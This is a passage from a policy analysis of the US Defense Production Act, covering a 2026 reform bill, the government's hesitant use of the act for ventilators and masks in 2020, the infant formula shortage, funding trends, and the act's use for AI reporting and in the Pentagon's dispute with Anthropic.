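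The bill would have made the 2026 energy awards harder to justify, because the energy secretary would have had to explain why upgrading coal plants was a cost-effective way to meet a defense need. President Trump waived that test. But the bill would also replace Congress's vote on large projects with a letter. That vote has been a weak check, since presidents have waived it fairly often.

The higher cap on the fund, $2 billion, is twice what the Defense Department requested in 2024, but it looks small beside the department's request for about $30.4 billion under the act for fiscal year 2027. New money would not count toward the cap in its first year. After that, uncommitted money above the cap would go back to the Treasury unless the budget director waived the limit, which could push agencies to commit money quickly. Moving the fund to the Treasury Department might also weaken the view, held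 by some defense officials in 2020, that the money was theirs.

The bill would require each agency with powers under Title I or Title III to write an annual strategy with a timeline, a spending plan and a list of every action it had taken, including priority ratings. The first round would have to include a plan for medical supplies, critical minerals and naval shipbuilding. Officials would rehearse using the act in a tabletop exercise at least once every five years. The budget director would hold back money from agencies that repeatedly failed to send complete reports. Even an annual list would improve on the poor records of 2020. The rehearsals might do more to help agencies act quickly, particularly HHS, which had little practice in 2020.

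The bill would slightly narrow the power to demand information by deleting "or appropriate, in his discretion" from section 705, leaving only information that is "necessary". Using the power would not require an emergency, so the Commerce Department could still send surveys to AI developers, though the companies would have a somewhat better argument against broad questions. The maximum fine for refusing to provide information, or for disobeying an order under Title I, would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.

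### Testing the emergency condition

The most important proposed limit on Title I would let the government use its powers only to address a national emergency, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service treats this as a condition on any use of Title I. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) seems narrower, because it adds the condition to section 101(b), which restricts only control of "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market".

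On the narrower reading, officials would need a declared emergency to decide which hospitals or states got scarce respirators, but not to place a rated order for them. This reading better fits both the wording and the way agencies use the act, since most ratings are on routine Pentagon contracts. But the choice between the two readings matters enough that Congress would be unwise to leave it to a court.

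#### Ventilators and masks in 2020

The government would have met the condition on January 31, 2020, when the health secretary declared a public health emergency. That was well before the president's first order under the act and HHS's first rated ventilator contracts, so on either reading the condition would not have changed their timing.

A second limit, on how long the government could control the civilian market, could have caused more trouble. The bill would allow control for no more than a year, plus 180 days if the president reported to Congress that the extension was essential. If the first year had begun with FEMA's April 2020 export order on respirators and gloves, it would have ended in April 2021. The president would probably have needed the extension, at least for gloves, because the United States still depended on imports.

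#### Infant formula in 2022

President Biden did not declare an emergency over infant formula. The COVID-19 public health emergency was still in force in May 2022, but the bill would require the government to use the powers "to address" the declared emergency. Government lawyers could have cited the pandemic's effect on supply chains, but that argument would have been weak because the main cause of the shortage was the closure of Abbott's plant.

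On the broad reading, it would have been safer for the health secretary to declare a separate public health emergency over formula. The secretary can do that alone and quickly, so the condition would have added a step without preventing the ratings. On the narrower reading, HHS would not have needed a declaration, because it only let Abbott and Reckitt put ratings on their own orders for ingredients and supplies.

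#### The threat to Anthropic in 2026

Davidson introduced his bill the day after Defense Secretary Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, but a bill this long was almost certainly in preparation before then. On the narrower reading, the bill's emergency condition would have been irrelevant to the dispute, because Hegseth wanted to change one customer's terms and had no plan to control the civilian AI market.

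On the broad reading, the Pentagon would have had to connect its demand to a declared emergency. No president had declared one over military AI, but dozens of others were in force, including a 2015 emergency over malicious cyber activity and a 1979 emergency over Iran. The war with Iran began around the time of Hegseth's deadline. The president could also have declared a new emergency. Anthropic could still have argued in court that removing two contract terms did not address any of these emergencies, but it would not have been certain to win.

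Several less prominent changes might have mattered more:

- The bill would delete "or appropriate" from the Title I powers, so that the president could require only what was "necessary". Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, which would have made necessity hard to show.
- It would let agencies waive regulations to speed up purchases of critical technologies. If Claude counted as one, the Pentagon might have tried to set aside the rule that lets companies refuse orders for things they do not supply. The Commerce Department can already override that ground, so the advantage would have been small.
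- It would send every lawsuit over an action under the act to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. Anthropic lost its case there in September 2026, after winning in a California district court.

The bill also would not settle whether Title I lets the government force a company to accept a new contract. It would amend Title I but keep the disputed wording about accepting contracts.

#### Emergencies that never end

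One objection to the condition is that a president can nearly always find a declared emergency to satisfy it. The National Emergencies Act lets a president renew an emergency every year without limit, and Congress can end one early only by passing a resolution that the president may veto. More than a year after declaring an energy emergency in January 2025, President Trump used it to justify spending on coal, transformers, oil and gas. While an emergency that broad is in force, the condition would hardly restrict the use of Title I for energy.

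The condition could still have some effect elsewhere, because officials would have to name an emergency and explain how their action relates to it, which would give companies something specific to challenge in court. The formula case shows that an existing emergency does not cover every problem. But recent presidents have not been reluctant to declare emergencies, and the condition would mostly restrain a president who was.

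### Broad powers, narrower powers or none

Some analysts who want broad discretion see the act as central to rebuilding the defense industry, and presidents of both parties have used it that way. In 2020, some members of Congress complained that President Trump was too slow to invoke it. The best argument for discretion is that Congress cannot predict the next crisis. A public health condition that works for a pandemic may not suit a shortage that begins with one contaminated factory, and a wrong guess by Congress could delay the response by weeks.

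Supporters of narrower powers have different complaints. Some members objected to President Biden's spending on clean energy under Title III, while Senators Warren and Kim, who wanted to keep a strong act, objected to Hegseth's threat under Title I. H.R. 7688 partly reflects these differences. It would limit some presidential decisions but also add public health to the definition of national defense, allow more money to build up, and let the government support mineral projects in NATO countries and other major allies. The 41 to 0 vote is therefore weak evidence that members agreed on how much to restrict the president.

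The case for letting the act expire draws on criticism of its effect on markets. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) describes it as a general tool that lets presidents of both parties subsidize industries they favor. The heat pump and coal awards support this criticism, but it applies mainly to Title III. Expiry would also end priority ratings for disaster relief and medical supplies, where the government has a better reason to put its orders ahead of others.

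The 2025 lapse is weak evidence of how the country would manage without the act, because it lasted only six weeks and existing contracts continued. Congress has shown little interest in going without the act for longer. The September extension passed by large margins, but members were voting on funding for the whole government, and probably few of them gave section 2004 much thought.

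## Why officials held back in 2020

President Trump, his advisers and business groups made most of their statements about using the act in 2020 during nine days in March, from his first order under the act on March 18 to his memorandum on General Motors (GM). But by March 18, 47 of the 68 days between the declaration of the public health emergency and HHS's first rated ventilator contracts had passed. A reason that explains the debate in late March may therefore explain little of the total delay.

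### Dislike of compulsion

On March 18, the president said he was invoking the act "just in case we need it", according to the transcript in Factba.se's *Press Conference* (2020). The next day, a reporter asked why he had not gone further, and he replied, "We hope we're not going to need that." On March 22, he compared using the act to nationalizing companies and said the announcement alone had "sent tremors through our business community". The last two quotations are from White House transcripts.

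The comparison was inaccurate, because the act no longer lets a president seize factories. But suspicion of the act was much older than the pandemic. Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* reports that in 2001 Phil Gramm, then the Republican chair of the Senate banking committee, called it the "most powerful and potentially dangerous American law".

Peter Navarro, the president's trade adviser, described the restraint as a tactic. He said on March 22 that the act had given him "quiet leverage" and that a strong leader could "take a light hand initially", according to CNN's *Trump And Coronavirus Task Force Hold Briefing* (2020).

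If reluctance to compel companies caused the delay, orders should have come late and fallen first on companies that resisted. The GM case roughly fits this pattern. On March 27, according to a transcript from the American Presidency Project, Navarro said that most companies had cooperated but that the administration had run into "roadblocks with GM". Officials at HHS, FEMA and the Defense Department also told GAO that the White House task force wanted a "tailored approach" to the act that would limit disruption to private industry. Their account is better evidence than the speeches because they had to carry out the policy.

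The president's reluctance did not last long, though. He signed the hoarding order on March 23, and within a week of the GM memorandum he had issued two more memoranda, one on 3M and one on exports. His dislike of compulsion also does little to explain why officials held back in February. HHS already had authority to rate medical orders for approved programs, and there is no public sign that it proposed a rated ventilator order that month for him to reject.

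### What business groups asked for

Like the president, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, opposed activating the act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Shuns War Powers to Speed Virus Goods After Chamber Balks* (2020), published on March 26. The article also reported that more than 100 former national security officials had urged the president to use it. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, cites a Chamber paper of March 20 that argued against compelling industry to make "massive changes to global production chains". On March 23, Senator Elizabeth Warren and several colleagues wrote to the Chamber demanding an explanation (U.S. Senate, 2020), after a press report that it and the heads of major corporations had lobbied against the act.

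The Chamber's reply was milder than its position paper. Bradley (2020), the Chamber's policy chief, wrote on March 25 that the act was "no panacea" and could not replace close cooperation between companies and government. He accepted its use against specific bottlenecks, praised the hoarding rules, and suggested that mask makers could expand production further if the act's voluntary agreements protected them from antitrust law. Two of these three uses carried little risk for an established manufacturer.

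The government's next steps suggest that the Chamber did not control its policy. Two days after Bradley's letter, the president issued his memorandum on GM. The antitrust protection that Bradley wanted came 143 days later, on August 17, when FEMA set up its voluntary agreement. If the government had mainly been serving the Chamber, it would probably have provided that protection first.

Companies also disagreed about the act, depending largely on whether they expected to gain or lose priority under it. Navarro said manufacturers had told him where in their supply chains they might need the act's help. Gittleson reported that New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, told reporters he had spoken to businesses that "would welcome it". The Energy and Policy Institute's *Energy companies in U.S. Chamber silent* notes that some energy companies in the Chamber had lobbied for years for the government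 to use the act to rescue coal plants.

Clearly, the Chamber lobbied and the president agreed with it, but it is much harder to show that the lobbying changed his mind, because he had his own objections. ProMarket, which criticized the Chamber, acknowledged that it did not know why the administration had waited.

### Leaving supplies to the states

On March 19 the president gave a different reason for not using the act. He said governors were supposed to be doing much of the buying, and the federal government was "not a shipping clerk". Three days later he called Washington "sort of a backup for the states". Vice President Mike Pence said the response would be "locally executed, state managed, and federally supported", and presented this as how FEMA normally worked.

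This belief could slow the use of ratings even if nobody objected to them. HHS normally must place an order before it can rate it. If officials expect 50 governors to buy the ventilators, they will place fewer federal orders and have fewer to rate.

Some of the president's critics thought he wanted to avoid blame for the shortages. His remarks are consistent with that, but they are also close to standard disaster policy, which lets the affected state lead. That makes sense in a hurricane, because other states can send help. It works badly when every state needs the same goods at once, but officials may have kept to it out of habit.

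The federal government soon took a direct role in supplying equipment. It had sent New York more than 186,000 N95 respirators by March 19, and in April HHS ordered over 187,000 ventilators. An administration determined to leave the problem to governors would not have taken these steps. Relying on states probably delayed large federal purchases in March, but the claim that the administration did so to escape responsibility is a guess about motive.

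### The shortages HHS had rehearsed

HHS had rehearsed a crisis similar to the COVID-19 pandemic seven months before the president said, on March 19, 2020, that "nobody in their wildest dreams" would have expected to need tens of thousands of ventilators. The exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from August 13 to 16, 2019, and simulated a new strain of bird flu spreading across the country. Nineteen federal departments and agencies took part, along with 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council.

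HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) warned that supplies of N95 respirators, ventilators and syringes would be limited and hard to restock. It predicted that other countries would keep supplies for their own people, and estimated that HHS would immediately need more than $10 billion in new funding for vaccines and other medical supplies.

The participants also could not work out how, or whether, Title I of the act would help them get medical supplies made in the United States. Some were unsure whether the health rule applied without a Stafford Act declaration. HHS added that the act's definition of national defense "does not explicitly include health care resources". That was true of the wording, but the definition had covered emergency preparedness since 1994, and HHS had its own rule for rating orders for drugs and medical devices.

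HHS seems to have lost track of that rule. It finished the rule in 2015, but its entry in a 2019 report to Congress described the rule as a draft, according to Brown (2020), in *The Defense Production Act and the Failure to Prepare for Catastrophic Incidents*. Jared Brown had worked on the act at the Transportation Department and then at the Congressional Research Service, and he describes years of neglect under presidents of both parties:

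- The George W. Bush administration assessed in 2006 how the act might help in a flu pandemic, and officials looked at it again during the H1N1 outbreak of 2009. Neither effort left a usable plan.
- In 2009 Congress told six departments to write Title I rules by July 2010. Transportation finished in 2012 and HHS in 2015. Defense had still not written its rule on water by April 2020.
- In 2014 Congress made senior officials sign statements agreeing with an annual report on Title I, partly in the hope that they would read it.
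- While helping Congress with oversight, Brown tried repeatedly to get any department's plan for using Title III in a crisis. He believes that none existed.

Nobody in industry commented on the health or transportation rules when the departments proposed them, so business opposition in March 2020 was probably more a reaction to the crisis than an established campaign against the act.

The exercise and the earlier plans are strong evidence that the shortages were foreseeable, but weaker evidence that HHS was ready to act. HHS told GAO in June 2020 that it had not carried out the exercise's recommendations before the pandemic. It had little time to do so, since the final report was dated January 2020, but it had much longer to act on the 2006 and 2009 work.

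### Few people who knew the act

Three of 20 HHS contracting officers had used Title I before the pandemic, and HHS had no formal training in it. GAO had recommended in 2008 that civilian departments consider putting ratings on contracts before an emergency. HHS said it had not done so because it could get what it needed on the ordinary market. This saved effort in normal years but left HHS staff with almost no practice.

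FEMA was not much better prepared. Its office for the act had four full-time employees. The government added 26 people from FEMA, HHS and the Pentagon during the response, but only some of them knew the act and many needed training, according to GAO's 2021 audit. Officials also had to invent a procedure for requests, which went through a joint FEMA and HHS office, a coordination group and the White House task force, all of which the administration created between January and April 2020.

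The Pentagon, by contrast, used ratings every day. But its officials mostly did so by adding a standard clause to contracts, so they learned little about dealing with unwilling suppliers. The Hudson Institute also found that the Pentagon offices responsible for the act were often short of staff. Still, the department knew how to give one program priority over others. In 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave the higher DX rating to armored vehicles that protected troops in Iraq from roadside bombs.

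HHS could have drawn on some of this experience sooner. Gittleson reported on March 25 that the Pentagon had discussed the act with HHS and FEMA but had received no formal requests to use it. After the 2019 exercise, HHS had complained that it had no way to assign work to other departments in a pandemic. HHS and the Pentagon did not sign an agreement on transferring money and buying supplies until April 23.

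The confusion was also public. On March 24, FEMA's administrator, Peter Gaynor, said that the government would use the act for the first time to get 60,000 test kits. A spokesperson then said that FEMA had bought the kits without it.

Once the White House had chosen a supplier, HHS was not much slower than the more experienced Pentagon. HHS signed a contract 12 days after the GM memorandum, and the Pentagon signed one with Puritan about nine days after the president's announcement on swabs. The deals were different, but the small gap suggests that inexperience mattered more before March 18 than after. A department that used ratings regularly might have put one on a ventilator order in February without waiting for the president.

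The agencies later tried to fix some of these problems. HHS created an office for the act in June 2020 and another to expand medical production that September. The Pentagon set up a permanent office in October 2020 to buy goods for other departments in emergencies. By October 2021 FEMA had identified ten employees who could help its office in a future crisis, fewer than half the number it had needed in 2020. HHS and the Pentagon had also missed an August 2021 deadline for a plan to make HHS less dependent on Pentagon contracting staff.

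### No set point for acting

The act lets the government use ratings when they are "necessary or appropriate" for national defense. It sets no number of patients, stock level or forecast at which officials must act. On March 19 the president said he would use the act if the country were "desperately in need" of something, then said he wanted to act before that happened. These are different tests, and a president who waits for desperate need will start too late for any factory to help.

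Officials also lacked the information to apply either test well. During the 2019 exercise, federal officials had asked states for a running count of ventilators in use, which some states did not track. Pence said on March 19 that he was increasingly confident there would be enough ventilators, because officials had found tens of thousands of machines that hospitals could convert. The head of the government's supply chain group later told GAO that the government had been caught off guard by the pandemic and had been catching up ever since.

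Uncertainty is a good explanation for hesitation in February, when forecasts varied widely and the United States had few confirmed cases. It is a poor explanation for late March because the president had formally found, in his order of March 18, that ventilators and protective equipment were scarce and essential. Officials could still reasonably disagree about how many to buy, but they had already accepted that there was a shortage.

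The vague standard also made early action easier in one respect, because HHS did not have to prove a shortage before rating an order for the stockpile. Officials could have bought a modest amount early, while the forecasts were uncertain, and more as the forecasts became clearer. An obvious first step would have been to accept Philips's January offer to speed up its stockpile ventilators.

### The practical case for waiting

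Some of the administration's hesitation may have been sensible. Ratings do little to increase supply, and many companies were already offering to help. Navarro said the drinks company Pernod Ricard needed clearance from three agencies to make hand sanitizer and started production the day he arranged it. Bradley pointed out that the act could not produce specialized machines overnight or turn a textile mill into an N95 factory.

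Companies' later accounts partly support this view. GAO interviewed representatives of six companies that had received federal money to expand medical production. Five said the money let them expand faster than they could have alone, and three said they would not have invested without it. Federal funding was often more useful than orders for adding new capacity.

The best example of a quick solution outside the act was a change in liability law that gave hospitals access to industrial masks already in production. Pence said that 3M was making 35 million N95s a month at one plant but could sell fewer than 5 million to hospitals, because the rest were industrial models. A law that the president signed on March 18 protected manufacturers from liability if they sold the industrial masks for medical use, which made over 30 million more masks a month available to hospitals without any priority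 rating.

But this example also weakens the case for waiting. The new law let masks go to hospitals instead of construction sites, without increasing the supply. A priority rating can have much the same effect, which is very useful when nurses and builders want the same product.

A reporter made a similar point on March 22, telling the president that governors were asking him to allocate supplies, not to take over manufacturing. The president replied, "You're right," and then said that coordination with the states was going well. His practical objection was that companies could not make products they did not understand, but he gave no comparable reason for refusing to allocate existing supplies.

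### Meat plants and infant formula

Two later cases help distinguish between these explanations. In April 2020 President Trump issued an order on meat plants within weeks of the outbreaks that cut their output. In 2022 President Biden, who had promised to use the act more fully, took 90 days to invoke it over the infant formula shortage.

| Possible cause of delay | Meat plants, 2020 | Infant formula, 2022 |
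|---|---|---|
| Dislike of compelling companies | Fits, since the order compelled none | Does not fit |
| Business opposition | Fits, since meatpackers wanted to operate | Little sign of it |
| Leaving the problem to states | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Weak capacity | Fits, since the order needed little follow-up | Fits poorly |
| No set point for acting | Fits partly, since closures were easy to see | Fits |
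| Limits of ratings | Does not fit | Fits |

The meat order suggests that President Trump was reluctant to command companies but much less reluctant to use the act on their behalf. It pressured states that might close plants, which is hard to reconcile with a general policy of leaving decisions to governors. He also signed it even though priority ratings could not return sick workers to the production line. However, by late April the White House had several weeks of practice with the act and would probably have moved faster on any order, which weakens the comparison.

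During the infant formula shortage, a president willing to use the act and a better-prepared department were not enough to prevent delay. HHS's new office was almost two years old. HHS authorized the first ratings four days after President Biden invoked the act, compared with 21 days between President Trump's first order and the ventilator contracts. The formula task was simpler, since HHS only had to let two manufacturers rate their own orders. But most of the delay came before the president's decision, as it had in 2020. Officials again had to judge how bad a shortage would become, and they had reason to doubt that ratings would solve it.

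Poor preparation and uncertainty about need best explain why officials held back in the weeks before March 18, 2020. Documents from before the pandemic and officials' own admissions support the first explanation, and the second would also apply to a president with very different views. President Trump's dislike of commanding companies explains part of the further delay in late March, when he publicly resisted calls to use the act. The practical limits of priority ratings were a fair reason for caution about new ventilator factories, but a weak reason not to direct existing masks to hospitals.

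The claims that the Chamber persuaded him to wait, or that he wanted governors to take the blame, rest mainly on inference. HHS records from February could change this assessment, particularly if they showed that a superior had refused a proposal for a rated order. GAO's audits cannot settle whether that happened because they count the government's actions only from March.

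## Why use of the act widened after 2020

Presidents used the act for a much wider range of purposes after 2020 but rarely used its most coercive powers. The times in the table are measured from the clearest official warning or the first formal step, depending on the case, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Case | Main power | What companies faced | Acute shortage? | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
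| Ventilators, 2020 | Title I | Rated orders, with payment | Yes | 68 days from the public health emergency to the first rated contracts |
| Respirators, 2020 | Titles I and III | Rated orders, export control, payment | Yes | About two months from the same emergency |
| Swabs, 2020 | Title III | Payment | Yes | About 88 days from the same emergency |
| Meat plants, 2020 | Title I finding and delegation | Letters, no binding order | Partly | Weeks after the outbreaks |
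| Infant formula, 2022 | Title I | Rated orders to suppliers | Yes | 90 days from the recall to invocation |
| Clean energy, 2022 | Title III | Payment | Transformers yes, heat pumps no | 17 months from determination to first heat pump awards |
| AI reports, 2023–24 | Title VII | Compulsory questions | No | 88 days from the order to the survey |
| Minerals, 2025 | Title III | Payment | Mostly a risk | Two weeks before China's export limits |
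| Anthropic, 2026 | Probably Title I | A threat | No | Three-day ultimatum, no order |
| Coal, grid and fuel, 2026 | Title III | Payment | Fuel prices high, coal need mostly in the future | 15 months from the energy emergency to the determinations |
| Munitions, 2026 | Title VII | An invitation to cooperate | Yes, after years of limited capacity | More than three months into the Iran war |

If the count for the medical goods started with HHS's pandemic exercise in August 2019, each would be more than five months longer.

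### Cheaper powers

After the pandemic, infant formula was the only one of these cases in which the government commanded companies. In most of the others it offered money, and it asked AI developers for information. These powers are politically easier for a president to use. A priority rating makes another customer wait, and that customer may be a patient who needs a medicine, whereas a Title III award goes to a willing recipient and spreads its cost over all taxpayers.

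President Trump's record fits this explanation. In March 2020 he compared using the act to nationalizing companies, but in 2025 his administration bought $400 million of stock in a mining company. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists investments under the act among the tools for taking ownership stakes in industry, which it calls the "build and own" function. Owning part of a company is closer to nationalization than issuing it a rated order. In 2020 he seems to have objected more to forcing companies to act, and perhaps to the criticism that would follow, than to government involvement in business.

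Two cases from 2026 suggest that the government's reluctance to use compulsion had weakened, at least against opponents the administration was willing to fight in public. The administration cited the act to override California law and restart an oil pipeline, and the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic. Joel Dodge, a policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, said in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that the government had never used the act to dictate a company's terms of service or to compel a product that the company considered unsafe. The evidence is limited, because Defense Secretary Hegseth never issued the order against Anthropic and the pipeline is only one case.

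Some of the wider use was also a return to earlier practice. The Hudson Institute notes that President Nixon gave the Trans-Alaska Pipeline priority access to materials in 1974. Under President Obama, the Navy committed $30 million to help start a biofuel industry, which Senator John McCain called an "alarming departure from the traditional use of this authority". For decades, though, agencies outside the Defense Department rarely used the act, according to *Economic Security Is National Security*, an essay in American Affairs that favors an active industrial policy. After 2020, presidents used it outside the department more often and had more money to spend.

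### What the pandemic left behind

During the pandemic, HHS gained staff and experience with the act that it had lacked. According to GAO, HHS set up an office for the act and, in February 2022, held a class on priority ratings for all its contracting officials. HHS had relied on the Pentagon to make Title III awards during the pandemic, but it took over that job in December 2023. Officials said the first presidential determination was slow and difficult to get, and that they expected the next one to be easier.

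Experience gained during the pandemic explains the act's uses in health much better than those elsewhere. The Energy Department had little part in buying pandemic supplies, but it became the main department using the act for heat pumps and coal. The Commerce Department had already done more than 75 industrial base assessments since 1986, so its ability to survey AI developers did not depend on the pandemic.

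The pandemic probably mattered more as a political precedent. Once two presidents had used the act for masks, vaccines and formula, it was harder to argue that a civilian use was improper in itself. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reported that in December 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called President Biden's approach inconsistent because he had used the act for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for chip production. She objected to his priorities while suggesting another broad use of the law.

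President Biden's AI reporting requirement in turn became a precedent. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out in 2026 that the requirement made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act did not cover AI at all. It did not show that the government could make any demand it liked, since requiring companies to answer questions is very different from compelling them to sell.

### Where the money came from

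Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the act since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. That total comes from five laws and excludes regular annual defense funding.

| Law | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| CARES Act, 2020 | $1 billion | COVID-19 |
| American Rescue Plan Act, 2021 | $10 billion | Medical supplies |
| Ukraine aid law, 2022 | $600 million | Munitions and minerals |
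| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | $500 million | Minerals and heat pumps |
| Budget law, 2025 | $1 billion | Not specified in the statute |

About 84 percent of the money was for one pandemic, so the total exaggerates how much Congress chose to spend on other goals. The increase is still large without the pandemic money. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, counts $952 million for Title III in fiscal years 2010 through 2019, or about $95 million a year, and at least $4.4 billion from 2020 through 2025, or more than $730 million a year.

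Funding from Congress made many of the later projects possible, but it did not always come before the decision to use the act. President Biden signed his heat pump determination before Congress had funded it, while President Trump had the $1 billion nine months before he signed the energy determinations. The AI reports needed no special appropriation, so funding cannot explain them.

There was also little agreement about what the 2025 money was for. Roll Call reported that the White House and Republican lawmakers had fossil fuel projects in mind when they backed it. But the Department of War's *Defense Production Act Purchases* (2026), an April budget document, allocated all $1 billion to defense: $900 million for missiles and munitions and $100 million for critical chemicals. President Trump signed the energy determinations the same month, and by late October the Energy Department had announced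 plans for up to $742 million.

The Congressional Research Service does not list a second $1 billion from Congress, so the two departments were apparently planning to spend the same money. If the Energy Department spent its full amount, no more than $258 million would remain for missiles and chemicals. In 2020, the Pentagon similarly moved most of its COVID-19 money from medical supplies to defense contractors. In both cases, Congress defined the purpose broadly enough for the administration to change its plans without a new vote.

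The Department of War requested $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027, more than twice what the five laws provided together. Only $477 million of that is ordinary annual funding. The other $29.95 billion is part of a $350 billion request for mandatory funding, which Congress provides outside the annual spending bills, as it did in the 2025 budget law. After this one-time expansion, the department expects its ordinary requests to be roughly in line with recent levels, at about $650 million to $780 million a year from 2028 to 2031.

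The request shows what the administration wanted but is not evidence that money was available in 2026. The September stopgap kept agencies at the previous year's funding (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*).

The department also probably could not spend $30 billion well. The Hudson Institute cites figures from one point in fiscal year 2025, when officials had committed only about 18 percent of $2 billion. Because the fund can carry over no more than $750 million, a $30 billion appropriation would put great pressure on officials to sign contracts quickly.

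### Broad wording and few lawsuits

The act defines national defense broadly, and the president decides what is essential to it. *The Defense Production Act Has Become a License for Central Planning*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, mocks President Biden's finding that home insulation was essential to national defense and questions whether any product would fail that test. It says that neither Congress nor, so far, the courts had stopped him.

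This wording was necessary for the later expansion but cannot explain its timing. Congress last widened the definition in 2009, and most of the new uses came more than ten years later. Since 2009, the expansion has mainly been in how presidents use the definition, although Grabow writes of an "ever-expanding definition" of national defense.

The lack of lawsuits has more to do with which powers presidents chose. A company that receives a grant has no reason to challenge it in court, and its competitors or taxpayers may struggle to show the direct injury that federal courts require. The leading AI developers did not object to compulsory reporting itself. Judges therefore had few chances to define the act's limits, so the lack of rulings against these uses is weak evidence that they were lawful.

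### Acting without Congress

A president who cannot get a bill through Congress has reason to look for authority in existing law. This explanation fits the AI order well, because Congress had passed no general law on advanced AI when President Biden signed it. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had been drafting AI legislation with the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, according to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). An opinion article, The Hill's *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn’t intelligent*, complained that the administration was setting up a regulatory scheme without any input from Congress.

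The same explanation partly fits clean energy. President Biden's main climate bill was stuck in the Senate when he signed the June 2022 determinations, though Congress passed a version two months later. The explanation fits the 2026 energy program poorly, because Republicans controlled both chambers, supported the spending and had already appropriated the money. The Iran war and high fuel prices explain the timing of that program better.

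None of these explanations covers every case. The act's broad wording made wider use possible, and the pandemic made such use familiar. Funding explains many of the energy, mineral and industrial projects, while a lack of legislation is the main explanation for the act's use in AI.

### Why officials chose the act for AI

The idea of applying the act to AI predates the 2023 order. In his 2021 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Baker wrote that the act's application to AI "can be substantial". He cited a 2020 paper on AI and national security by Ben Buchanan, published by the same center. Buchanan later became a White House adviser on AI and publicly defended the reporting requirement. People close to the policy had probably thought about the act before 2023, though this does not show that Baker's report led to the order.

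One reason officials gave for the requirement, Politico reported, was that AI threatened national security seriously enough to justify using the act. Senator Rounds replied, "There's not a national emergency". The act's power to collect information did not require an emergency, but many people understood the act as an emergency law.

At the Hoover Institution event in January 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the act was "authority that we have because of the president", according to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*. She said her department would use it to survey companies so that officials could review their safety data. She also said companies would have to report every time they trained a new large language model, but the requirement covered only the largest models.

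Buchanan gave a reason closer to product safety. Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024) quotes him saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". This is a sensible goal, but it has less to do with defense production than the Commerce Department's statement that September that defense companies would depend on these models. Buchanan's explanation helped critics who said the administration was using the act as a substitute for AI regulation.

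In June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, asked Raimondo why she had chosen this law. She pointed to its use for semiconductors and other purposes, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). The foundation, which opposed the requirement, said she had not defended it. Her answer shows how officials relied on precedent, though an investment in chips under Title III is a poor precedent for questions under Title VII.

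The requirement was easier to impose because it placed little burden on companies. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) reported that the order built on voluntary commitments that seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had made that July. The government faced much less resistance than if it had ordered them to stop training a model or sell it on new terms, though Politico reported that industry advocates still opposed the requirement.

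The reporting requirement was easy to revoke mainly because one president had created it by order, so the next could end it by order. A statute would have been harder to repeal, whatever it cost companies. The reports' low cost was a weaker reason. In March 2025 President Trump also rescinded President Biden's findings on green energy materials, the Hudson Institute notes, although that program had spent money.

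Low cost may still have mattered indirectly. A factory grant gives workers, local politicians and a company something to lose if the program ends. The AI reports created no such supporters outside government, and ending them saved the companies some work. The public had not seen any of the answers, so it was hard for anyone to show what the government would lose. If the Commerce Department had published even a short summary of what it learned, the requirement might have been easier to defend.

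### Preparedness or ordinary economic policy

Critics say that presidents have turned an emergency power into ordinary economic policy. Grabow says a limited wartime tool has become a broad executive power over the economy. Mehra, writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, argues that presidents used the act improperly three times before the AI order, for meat plants, President Biden's planning for future pandemics, and infant formula.

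Mehra argues that shortages in one part of the food supply do not threaten national defense when people can eat something else, and that many families could buy store-brand formula instead of Abbott's. This seems too confident about formula, because other manufacturers could not quickly replace Abbott's output, and some babies need a particular product. Mehra argues more convincingly that federal rules had limited competition, and that officials had three months to respond before the president invoked the act.

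Supporters of wider use think Congress intended the act to be used in these same cases. Tucker (2024), of the progressive Roosevelt Institute, told a House subcommittee that the act's purpose is to keep both the military and the civilian economy healthy. Tirumala (2026), at Vanderbilt, considers how the act's civilian powers could help with current problems in *Civilian Mobilization Under the Defense Production Act*.

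The law's statement of policy, which Mehra quotes, favors the defenders on one important point because it covers defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". The government also used the act from the start to build capacity. US aluminum production roughly doubled between 1950 and 1954, from 720,000 to 1.5 million tons a year. Mehra accepts that the government can pay for production it may need in a future emergency, so the disagreement is often about how close the connection to defense must be.

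But officials can justify almost anything as preparedness if they do not have to say what they are preparing for. A convincing case would identify a likely shortage, estimate how much capacity the country lacks, and explain why companies will not build it themselves. The case for federal funding of respirator factories in 2020 met most of that standard. The critics' description better fits President Trump's October 2026 petroleum determination, which gave no estimate of missing capacity, and President Biden's case for heat pumps, which was only distantly connected to military supply.

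### Evidence on results

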